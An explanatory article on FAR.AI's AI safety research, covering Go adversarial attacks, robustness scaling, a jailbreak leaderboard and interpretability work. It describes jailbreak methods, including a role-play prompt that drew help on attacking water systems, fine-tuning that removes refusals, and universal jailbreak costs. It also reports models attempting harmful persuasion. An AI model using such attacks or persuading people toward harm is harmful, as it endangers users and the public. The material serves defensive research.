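# FAR.AI's research blog and its Alignment Workshop talks

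## What is FAR.AI, and what does it publish?

FAR.AI is a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety and security of artificial intelligence (AI). Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins founded it in July 2022. Its researchers study how AI systems fail, especially when someone is trying to make them fail, and publish the results in academic papers and on a blog. Its events staff run conferences, including the Alignment Workshops, and post recordings of the talks.

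Gleave, the chief executive, did a PhD in AI at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell and had worked at Google DeepMind, according to the profile *Adam Gleave* on FAR.AI's site. For most of 2022, FAR.AI operated as a project of an existing charity, the Players Philanthropy Fund. It incorporated separately that October, according to its disclosure page, *We are committed to transparency*. By the end of 2023 it had 12 full-time staff, five of them technical, and ran a shared office for about 40 people working on AI safety. At the start of 2026 it had 15 researchers and planned to have more than 30 within a year.

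*What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), an end-of-year review, described FAR.AI as "an AI safety research incubator and accelerator". FAR.AI planned to try several lines of research that were too large for individual academics and unsuited to for-profit companies, then put more people on whichever looked promising. By 2026 it was calling itself "an AI security research and adoption non-profit". "Security" refers to a focus on attackers and misuse, and "adoption" means getting AI companies and governments to use the findings. FAR.AI pursues adoption by testing models before release, consulting, advising officials and publicly ranking models.

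### Some basic ideas

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. In a board game, the reward can be for winning. Nobody can write a formula for a task like "write a helpful answer", so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score behaviour, and then train the system to raise that score. This makes alignment difficult because the system learns to raise the score even when doing so departs from what people intend.

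Robustness is how well a system keeps working when someone tries to make it fail. One way to measure it is to train an adversary, a system built only to find the weaknesses of another system, the victim. FAR.AI researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a leading Go program that plays far above the best humans. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the victim on the attacks that beat it so that it learns to resist them.

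For chatbots and other language models, the attacker is usually a person who wants dangerous help. Developers therefore add safeguards: training the model to refuse, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitors. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block. It can be very short. In the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, Jung Hyun-jung (2026) described a demonstration at FAR.AI's Singapore office. A model refused to explain how to attack the control systems of a city's water supply, but it began to help after a brief added instruction to answer as an actor playing a part.

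An attacker can also change the model itself. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can remove its refusals. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but an attacker does not need that service for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change.

### The blog

The blog's index, *News*, lists almost sixty posts between March 2023 and November 2026. Many summarise papers. Others report tests of new models, sometimes within weeks of release, or recount what speakers said at an event. A smaller number cover the organisation's own news, such as grants, contracts and awards.

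Research posts usually list the researchers as authors, while event reports and organisational news mostly appear under the byline *FAR.AI Staff*. A post normally has a plainer and more alarming title than its paper. *STACK: Adversarial Attacks on LLM Safeguard Pipelines* became "Layered AI Defenses Have Holes", and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* became "Beyond the Board". The posts leave out most of the validation work and sometimes describe a result imprecisely. For example, one post on persuasion reports that "the Claude models" refused some controversial topics, but the paper reports refusals by one Claude model and two OpenAI models. The paper is therefore the better source for details about a particular number or model. Some tests of new models, however, were published directly as posts.

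The blog's subjects have changed along with FAR.AI's description of itself. Of nine posts from 2023, five present research ideas: attacks on Go programs, the wider problem of vulnerable AI systems, traces of human values inside language models, rewards specified in ordinary language, and networks that are easier to interpret. Only one, on flaws in the services around OpenAI's GPT-4, tests a commercial product. The nineteen posts from 2026 include seven event reports and five tests of commercial models or tools from American and Chinese companies. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, is now mainly a way to detect deception. Several recent posts are about lie detectors, which are classifiers that predict whether a model is being deceptive, often from its internal activations. The blog no longer covers Go or the puzzle games of its early years.

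### Money and ties

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments FAR.AI received during 2025 and lists five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. It presents the funding as diversified but doesn't give the amount from each supporter. Longterm Wiki's grants database entry, *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, lists a single award of $28,675,000 over three years from Open Philanthropy in September 2025. If the total includes that award, one foundation supplied most of it. The same foundation had previously given $1.8 million for events and outreach in 2024 (Open Philanthropy, *FAR AI — AI Field Building*) and $12 million for FAR.AI to pass on to other researchers (FAR.AI, *Grantmaking*).

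Among FAR.AI's supporters, the AI Safety Fund is the one linked to the companies whose models FAR.AI tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, supports the fund. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, leading AI developers and philanthropists set up the fund in late 2023 with a little over $10 million. That sum covers every project the fund supports, so FAR.AI's share is probably small compared with the money it receives from foundations.

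Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that FAR.AI tests models before release for many of the leading developers. These models included OpenAI's GPT-5. In the newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI reported that GPT-5 had stronger safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse than earlier OpenAI models. It said its testers still got past all the real-time safeguards, and that OpenAI addressed the weakness before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also wrote that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixes and do not promise to act.

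FAR.AI also works for a regulator of these companies. The European Commission's AI Office, which evaluates the most powerful models under the EU's AI Act, chose it in early 2026 to lead a consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) sets out three years of work: modelling how AI could help someone build such weapons, developing tests and thresholds, attacking models to see what help they give, and briefing the Commission on new developments. The other core partners are SaferAI and SecureBio, and SecureBio (2026) confirmed the arrangement. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on harmful manipulation under the same tender. The whole six-part tender was worth €9 million, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

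This matters because FAR.AI now ranks the same companies' safeguards. Its AI Security Leaderboard of July 2026 placed models from Anthropic and OpenAI well above models from Google and xAI, and FAR.AI had earlier helped Anthropic and OpenAI repair safeguards. The ranking alone cannot show whether FAR.AI favoured its partners or whether companies that invite outsiders to attack their safeguards end up with better ones, though the second explanation is at least as likely.

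FAR.AI sets out its consulting policy on the page *We are committed to transparency*. It charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, to avoid subsidising them, and caps their share of its annual revenue at 10%. It keeps the right to publish insights that are not confidential and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It may withhold a finding to prevent harm, for instance until a developer has fixed a flaw, but not to spare a company commercial embarrassment. It also promises to label work that draws on paid consulting.

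These commitments are stronger than a bare claim of independence, but they leave gaps. FAR.AI signs non-disclosure agreements, so it often cannot discuss what it found in a model before release, though it promises never to give up its freedom to comment on models the public can use. Readers therefore cannot compare the public ranking with the private results. The cap also covers charities "acting on behalf of for-profit developers", but the policy leaves unclear whether the AI Safety Fund is one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the ranking as independent without listing which of the four developers have been clients, though doing so would take only one line.

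### Reach, and the persuasion tests

FAR.AI's work gets attention outside the field. By the end of 2023, the *Financial Times*, *The Times* and *Ars Technica* had covered it, and in 2026 Gleave discussed the leaderboard at length on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. FAR.AI also says on its *Research* page that witnesses have cited its work in testimony to the US Congress. This attention doesn't show whether the work changes any models. The best case for checking that is a 2025 test of persuasion.

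In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model would try to talk someone into something harmful. Earlier studies had mostly measured whether persuasion succeeded, but nobody can ethically test that on people when the subject is joining a terrorist group, so the team measured attempts instead. They wrote 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial topics, conspiracy theories, undermining human control over AI, and acts that everyone agrees are harmful, such as murder and trafficking.

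Each test is a conversation between two models. The model under test is told to persuade a user of the statement. GPT-4o plays the user, whose belief in the statement starts at no more than 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. After each message, another copy of GPT-4o judges whether it was an attempt to persuade, and a smaller model checks for outright refusals. The main comparison uses the first of three rounds.

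Every model argued for the harmless statements, but the models differed widely on the plainly harmful ones. GPT-4o tried to persuade on 59 of 100 harmful topics, yet refused all 100 requests for direct help with the same acts. Its developers had apparently trained it not to assist with a crime but overlooked the case where it persuades someone else to commit one. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in around 30% of cases, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused almost every time. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on data that included a jailbreak cut its refusal rate from 9–39%, depending on the kind of harm, to 2% or less.

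Because one model was judging another, Kowal and colleagues had three researchers label a sample of messages by hand. The judge agreed with their majority 84% of the time, and 77% on the harmful topics. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 56% to 74% when they swapped in four other judges and a different simulated user. So the test can separate a model that usually complies from one that usually refuses, but a ten-point gap between models means little. The test also doesn't show whether an attempt would convince anyone. A separate study with nearly 3,000 people, reported in FAR.AI's newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment*, found that GPT-4o was as good at strengthening belief in conspiracy theories as at weakening it.

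The researchers sent an early version of the paper to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote in the blog post *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) that Google quickly began work on the problem and that the latest Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to attempt persuasion on extreme topics than earlier versions. That autumn, FAR.AI wrote in its newsletter that the persuasion test and its own attacks on GPT-5 had "led to OpenAI and Google implementing fixes".

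The persuasion test is weak evidence of influence on OpenAI. GPT-5 scored near zero, but o3 and o4-mini had already refused almost everything in the original test, so GPT-5 may only have continued their pattern. The evidence for Google is stronger because the rate fell between versions of one model after the disclosure, though later events make it less convincing.

In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues ran the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. The table compares how often models attempted persuasion on the plainly harmful topics.

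| Developer | 2025 test | February 2026 retest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 59% | GPT-5.1: near zero |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Opus: around 30% | Claude Opus 4.5: near zero |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: around 30% | Gemini 3 Pro: about 90% at low reasoning effort, about 25% at high |

The retest's main finding, that Gemini 3 Pro complies with almost any request, thus holds for the setting where the model reasons least before answering. The wording of the instruction matters less. When the researchers removed the lines calling the exercise a research study and urging the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it", Gemini 3 Pro still made attempts on 75% of the harmful topics. They also compared successive releases of Gemini Pro over the previous year and found that the rate rose and fell with no trend. The drop after the disclosure to Google may therefore have been due to a fix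 that the next model lacked, or it may have been part of the same fluctuation.

In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google likewise found the model more inclined to manipulate than its predecessors, but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues objected that the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled on average, in a trial too small to confirm the difference, and concluded that greater effectiveness was the most likely explanation. The error bars span almost the whole chart, so their conclusion is hardly better supported than Google's. The trial also covered different subjects. Google DeepMind (2026) has since explained that it tests safeguards on subjects such as terrorism and child safety separately from its research on manipulation.

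## Do stronger AI systems become harder to defeat?

Google's newer Gemini models did not do steadily better on the persuasion test, even as they became generally more capable. FAR.AI had already studied whether more capable systems are more robust in a simpler setting, the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The adversary beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even though it loses to human amateurs.

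### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it. KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The search uses those estimates to explore how the game might continue. Each step of the search is called a visit, and KataGo plays better with more visits. It learned by self-play, playing an enormous number of games against itself.

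Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network so that it could not learn during the attack, then trained a second network, the adversary, on games against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not need access to the network's parameters.

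The adversary also searches ahead, but it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In self-play, a Go program predicts its opponent's moves with its own network, because the opponent is a copy of itself. Using KataGo's network let the adversary find moves that are bad in general but work because KataGo answers them badly. An untrained network would lose almost every game against the full-strength program, so the researchers began with early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved. Later they also gave KataGo more search.

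The first adversary exploited a quirk of scoring to win 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It left a few stones inside an area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. Under the computer Go rules that KataGo used, the stones stayed on the board and KataGo got no points for the area around them. One could fairly object that this was a dispute about rules and not a failure at Go, although KataGo had trained under those rules.

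This objection does not apply to the second adversary. The researchers altered KataGo so that it could not pass until passing could no longer affect the result, and the first adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the altered program and got an adversary that wins by capturing stones. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group and then surrounds it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically puts its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack also works on the unaltered KataGo, so the patch did not create the weakness.

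At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the cyclic adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. A search that deep takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so more search helps but isn't a practical defence. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

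People can also learn the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server, without computer assistance. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. The adversary was less successful against two other superhuman programs, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But human players have beaten both with the cyclic strategy, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

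### Three attempts to fix it

Go should be a good domain for building a robust system, because the attacker has few legal moves, the victim is superhuman, and a person can easily teach a beginner to avoid the trap. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already started on the first defence. From December 2022, he began a small fraction of KataGo's self-play games from positions containing the cyclic trap. The updated program defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary that used a bigger, longer ring and beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and can't recapture because of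 the rule against repeating a position. That adversary won 91% of games against a slightly older version at 512 visits, but it did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

The second defence was repeated adversarial training. In each round, the researchers trained the victim further, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then froze the victim and trained the adversary to beat it again. The victim from the ninth round could beat all the earlier adversaries, and it lost so few games to the attacks it had trained on, a low single-digit percentage, that testing it only on those attacks would have suggested the problem was nearly solved.

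The researchers then trained the adversary again, against the ninth network. At 65,536 visits, the network lost 42% of its games to this new adversary, which had taken 26% as much compute to train as the network. The new adversary still used a ring, but with a smaller group of its own stones inside. Humans can handle both versions of the trap about equally easily. The network had learned to handle the versions it had already faced, but its defense did not work reliably against a new one.

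The nine rounds made the network somewhat harder to defeat. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended network's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Even so, the defender has to resist every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players when given enough search, but at 65,536 visits it lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Tseng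 and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may rarely see the positions it misjudges.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result from a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The cyclic attack's chance of success was about 70% against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. But they measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, not against a new adversary trained to beat the mixed network. The ninth defended network also did well against old attacks, so this is weak evidence that the mixed design is robust.

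Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. In their repeated training, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Faster ways of generating varied attacks might therefore let a defender train against enough of them to become robust, though nobody has yet shown this in Go.

### Does scale help language models?

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. The problem is more urgent for language models. In an October talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) asked whether the first models capable of causing large-scale harm would still be defeated by simple attacks. Making models bigger and training them on more data had solved other problems that resisted a decade of research, so it might solve this one too.

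Gleave was presenting early results from a study whose final version is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025). The study used two families of open-weight models: Pythia, in ten sizes up to about 12 billion parameters, and the newer Qwen2.5, up to 14 billion. Most of the experiments used models fine-tuned as classifiers, which sort text into two categories. The six classification tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews and telling harmful answers from harmless ones. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models would refuse harmful requests.

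Robustness to attack is easy to measure in classifiers. The researchers took examples that a model classified correctly, let an automated attack add a short string of text, and counted how often the answer became wrong. Without special training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. Attackers could improve much more dependably, because using more compute steadily raised their success rate.

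On several tasks, adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute in total because each round took more.

Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, A, against the compute the defender has used for adversarial training, D, with both axes logarithmic. A straight line on such a plot means that A is proportional to D raised to the power *s*, where *s* is the line's slope. If *s* is 1, doubling the defender's compute doubles the compute the attacker needs. If *s* is 0.5, the attacker needs only about 41% more.

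The slope was below 1 for every model size studied, so attackers lead in the sense that they gain when both sides double their compute. But their advantage shrank as the models grew, since larger models take more compute to attack as well as to train adversarially. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. Larger models were also more robust when the attack string appeared in a slightly different place than in training, though no model was reliably robust when the string appeared at the start of the text.

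The forecast extends a trend well beyond the models in the study, and that trend is clearest for Pythia on the spam task. The study also tested only one defence. In the 2024 talk, Gleave gave a further reason for doubt, which was that bigger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit, so attackers have reason to spend more. Gleave described the balance as "still very offense dominated", with defenders needing orders of magnitude more compute than attackers, but still recommended adversarial training to the large developers because it worked and they could afford it. Gleave also told the audience that doubling adversarial training would double the compute an attacker needs. This was slightly too optimistic, since the final study found that the compute needed less than doubles.

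### Safeguards on commercial models

Experience with commercial models also suggests that intelligence alone does not make a model robust. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described two years of testing by a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The team needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Davies credited the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards, but said the team had still broken every model it tried. In a public attack competition, scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained less than 10% of the differences in robustness between models.

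That investment protects a model only while the safeguards stay in place. Fine-tuning can remove them, as FAR.AI's researchers found with GPT-4o in the persuasion study. Davies reported much less progress on models whose parameters an attacker can change directly. On The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave said that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI left open-weight models out of the first version of its AI Security Leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them.

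*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The team used 360 requests, split evenly between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical questions and half stated a harmful aim more openly. The team ran 1,500 attacks drawn largely from public sources, with 1,000 chosen at random and 500 by an experienced tester. They tried each attack on a few requests first, moved those that did well to larger sets, and ran only the ones that kept doing well on all the requests in a domain.

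| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The last two figures are statistical lower bounds. The team found no successful attack in a limited sample, but a larger sample might contain one, so they calculated the least an attacker would probably have to spend to find one this way.

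Another AI model judged whether each answer complied, stayed on topic and contained enough harmful detail. Timm and colleagues checked its judgments against 600 human-labelled responses. The model wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks, so the counts are more likely too low than too high. Errors of that size can't explain the gap between hundreds of jailbreaks and none.

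Grok and Gemini resisted attacks much better on biology than on the other subjects. Gleave said on the podcast that this was because developers started with biology and have had longer to improve those safeguards. Dangerous questions are also easier to separate from legitimate ones in biology than in chemistry, where manufacturing knowledge has many ordinary uses. Still, the difference suggests that Grok's and Gemini's developers could do better on the other subjects if they prioritized them.

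The zeros for Claude and GPT should be read with more caution because the test left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the model does. These attacks cost too much to run at this scale, but Timm and colleagues wrote that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In the Go experiments, the ninth network also looked safe until someone trained an attacker against it. Gleave said that finding a universal jailbreak in the leading models still takes FAR.AI's experts a matter of weeks.

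The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on July 1 after addressing the jailbreak. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later, so its leaderboard result reflects the model after the fix.

Timm and colleagues list other limits. They tested chat models, not agents that carry out tasks, and did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct. The prices are useful for comparing models, but they are based on an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so $58 is not what a random member of the public would pay.

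FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the ranking. It requires a model to resist the kinds of widely available attack used in the test, with defences that other developers already run. A model that fails lacks protections its competitors have, but passing does not show that a model is secure. Something like this is needed, since *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research institute GovAI, found no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them across models.

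To meet the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend layering refusal training, filters, and monitors of the model's written reasoning and internal activity, so that an attack that gets past one layer may fail at the next. Gleave would start by monitoring the written reasoning, because even a jailbroken model tends to write down the harmful thing it is about to do. Layers help less when they share a weakness, and Gleave warned that monitors of internal activity can fail together with the model.

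The ranking fits this advice, since Anthropic and OpenAI, whose safeguards FAR.AI earlier helped repair, have spent more than a year building layered systems. But four models are too few to show which layers made the difference. Timm and colleagues also left out an attack from STACK, FAR.AI's own paper on defeating layered defences.

These results have changed Gleave's mind. After a decade of arguing that attackers had the advantage, Gleave said on the podcast that defenders now seem to have it "with the right technologies", at least when the attacker wants long, detailed help with something harmful. A classifier only has to make one mistake to be fooled, but to give this kind of help, a model has to assist with a harmful plan for thousands of words without triggering any of the monitors. Gleave was less hopeful about cybersecurity, where the same knowledge serves attackers and defenders.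 In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still wrote that current safeguards "are not robust". Both views can be true, because defenders can have the advantage without yet having built good enough defences.

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds.

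| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% chance per attempt would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 50. But a single success achieves much less than a universal jailbreak, so these percentages can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices. OpenAI's models again did better than Google's, but here the attack success rates differ by a factor of only about two to four.

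## Can researchers set an AI's goals and see what it is doing inside?

A model can pursue a goal its developers never intended, even when no one is attacking it. In its early research, FAR.AI looked for easier ways to specify goals and for ways to see what a network is doing internally.

### Describing a goal in a sentence

Training a reward model normally takes many human judgments, which are expensive to collect. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) instead used CLIP, an existing model that connects images with text, as the source of reward when teaching a simulated robot poses such as kneeling.

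CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. CLIP is trained so that an image and its caption get vectors that point in similar directions. The researchers wrote "a humanoid robot kneeling" and computed the vector for that phrase once. During the robot's training, the simulator drew the robot, CLIP turned each picture into a vector, and the reward was the cosine of the angle between that vector and the phrase's, so a closer match earned a higher reward.

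The picture also contains things that have nothing to do with kneeling, such as the floor. To reduce their effect, the researchers added a baseline description, "a humanoid robot". Let **g**, **b** and **s** be the vectors for the goal, the baseline and the picture, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through **b** and **g**. The corrected reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖ α·proj(**s**) + (1 − α)·**s** − **g** ‖²

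where proj(**s**) is the point on L nearest to **s**, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. When α is 0, the formula reduces to the plain cosine.

The formula is easier to follow if the distance from picture to goal is split in two. Let *t* be the distance from proj(**s**) to **g** along the line, and *d* the distance from **s** to the line. By Pythagoras' theorem,

R = 1 − ½ (*t*² + (1 − α)²*d*²)

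The line runs from "robot" to "kneeling robot", so *t* roughly measures how far the robot is from kneeling, and *d* covers everything else in the picture. In an invented example, a standing robot has *t* = 0.6 and *d* = 1.0, and a kneeling one has *t* = 0.3 and *d* = 1.1. Without the correction, their rewards are 0.32 and 0.35. With α at 0.5, the rewards are about 0.70 and 0.80, which gives kneeling a much clearer advantage. Setting α to 1 would ignore *d* completely, but some of what *d* covers may matter, and intermediate values usually worked better.

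The robot learned five of the eight tasks with a 100% success rate: kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. One of the researchers judged 100 attempts per task and counted a success when the robot held the pose for at least half the time. This test is rather loose and the judge had a stake in the result, but the team published videos so that others could check. These runs used the plain cosine. In a separate comparison on kneeling, the correction brought the reward closer to human labels, especially with smaller CLIP models.

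The robot put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. The robot knelt in 36% of attempts with the simulator's original graphics. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%.

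The robot learned to kneel only when the largest of four CLIP models provided the reward. With the other three, the success rate was 0%, even though the reward's agreement with human labels improved smoothly with model size. Scale helped here, but it helped only unevenly when FAR.AI tested language models against attacks. The smooth improvement in agreement also didn't show how large a CLIP model had to be for training to work.

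The robot did kneel, rather than settle into some other posture that CLIP wrongly scored highly. Harder goals leave more room for such errors. Rocamonde and colleagues left it to future work to test the reward under stronger optimisation, and they warned that one sentence may leave out much of what a person wants.

### Replacing activations with codes

Researchers can set a good reward and still not know what the trained network has learned. A network's internal state consists of activations, long vectors of numbers in which many pieces of information overlap, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) changed the network itself to make this state easier to read.

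The researchers inserted codebooks at many points in a trained network. Each codebook is a fixed-size list of vectors called codes. When an activation vector reaches a codebook, the program computes its cosine similarity to every code, picks the *k* most similar codes and replaces the vector with their sum. Each code is therefore either on or off. The researchers then fine-tuned the model so that the codes and the rest of the network adapted to each other.

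This makes models somewhat less accurate. A model with 410 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia in the ordinary way, predicted the next token (a word or part of one) correctly 50.5% of the time. With codebooks in its attention heads, which move information between words, and *k* set to 8, it was right 46.7% of the time. Tamkin and colleagues describe the loss as modest, but an ordinary model with 160 million parameters was as accurate as the larger one with codebooks. The accuracy of a much smaller model trained on children's stories fell less, from 59.3% to 57.9%.

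To find out what a code means, the researchers looked at passages that switched it on, guessed its meaning, and then switched it on themselves to see whether the output changed as expected. They first tried this on number sequences from a simple machine with 100 states, where they knew exactly what the network had to keep track of. Codes identified the machine's states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. When they replaced the codes for one state with those for another, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to what would follow the new state.

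However, the network the researchers analysed could use only one code at a time in each codebook. Only 64% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97% for the original network. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised this to 96%, but a sum of 128 codes is harder to interpret than a single code.

Switching on codes also changed what the language models wrote about. With the "dragon" codes on, the share of children's stories that mentioned a dragon rose from 2.5% to 65%. The codes were on at every word, but the dragon often appeared only when the story had a natural place for it. In the Wikipedia model, football normally came up in 7.5% of passages. That rose to 47.5% when the researchers replaced one of the eight active codes in each relevant head, and to 95% when they replaced all eight. These experiments show control over topics in small models. Tamkin and colleagues did not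 test whether codes could control something like honesty.

### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible, and a good player has to plan ahead. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one move to the next. The network learned through reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and a small penalty for every step, but it was not explicitly trained to plan.

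The researchers gave the network extra computing steps by showing it the opening position several times before letting it move. Six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, with larger gains on harder levels. In levels that it solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

The network also gained computing time by sometimes pacing in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though every step reduced its reward. To check whether this was an accident of training, the researchers gave it other ways to wait. Six extra computing steps at the start removed about 75% of the early pacing. When they replaced a circle with the same number of computing steps, the network then made the same moves it had made after pacing, for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Networks trained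 with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty often used that instead of pacing.

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a plan by training probes, simple models that read a particular fact from a network's activations. One probe predicted which way a box would move from each square, with over 90% accuracy up to 50 steps ahead. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so they also edited the activations to represent a different move. The box went in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions and left out moves that would plainly jam the box, at least one worked in 82.5% of cases. This is good evidence that the network stores a plan and acts on it. They found no sign that it compares several plans and picks the best, though they had low confidence in that conclusion.

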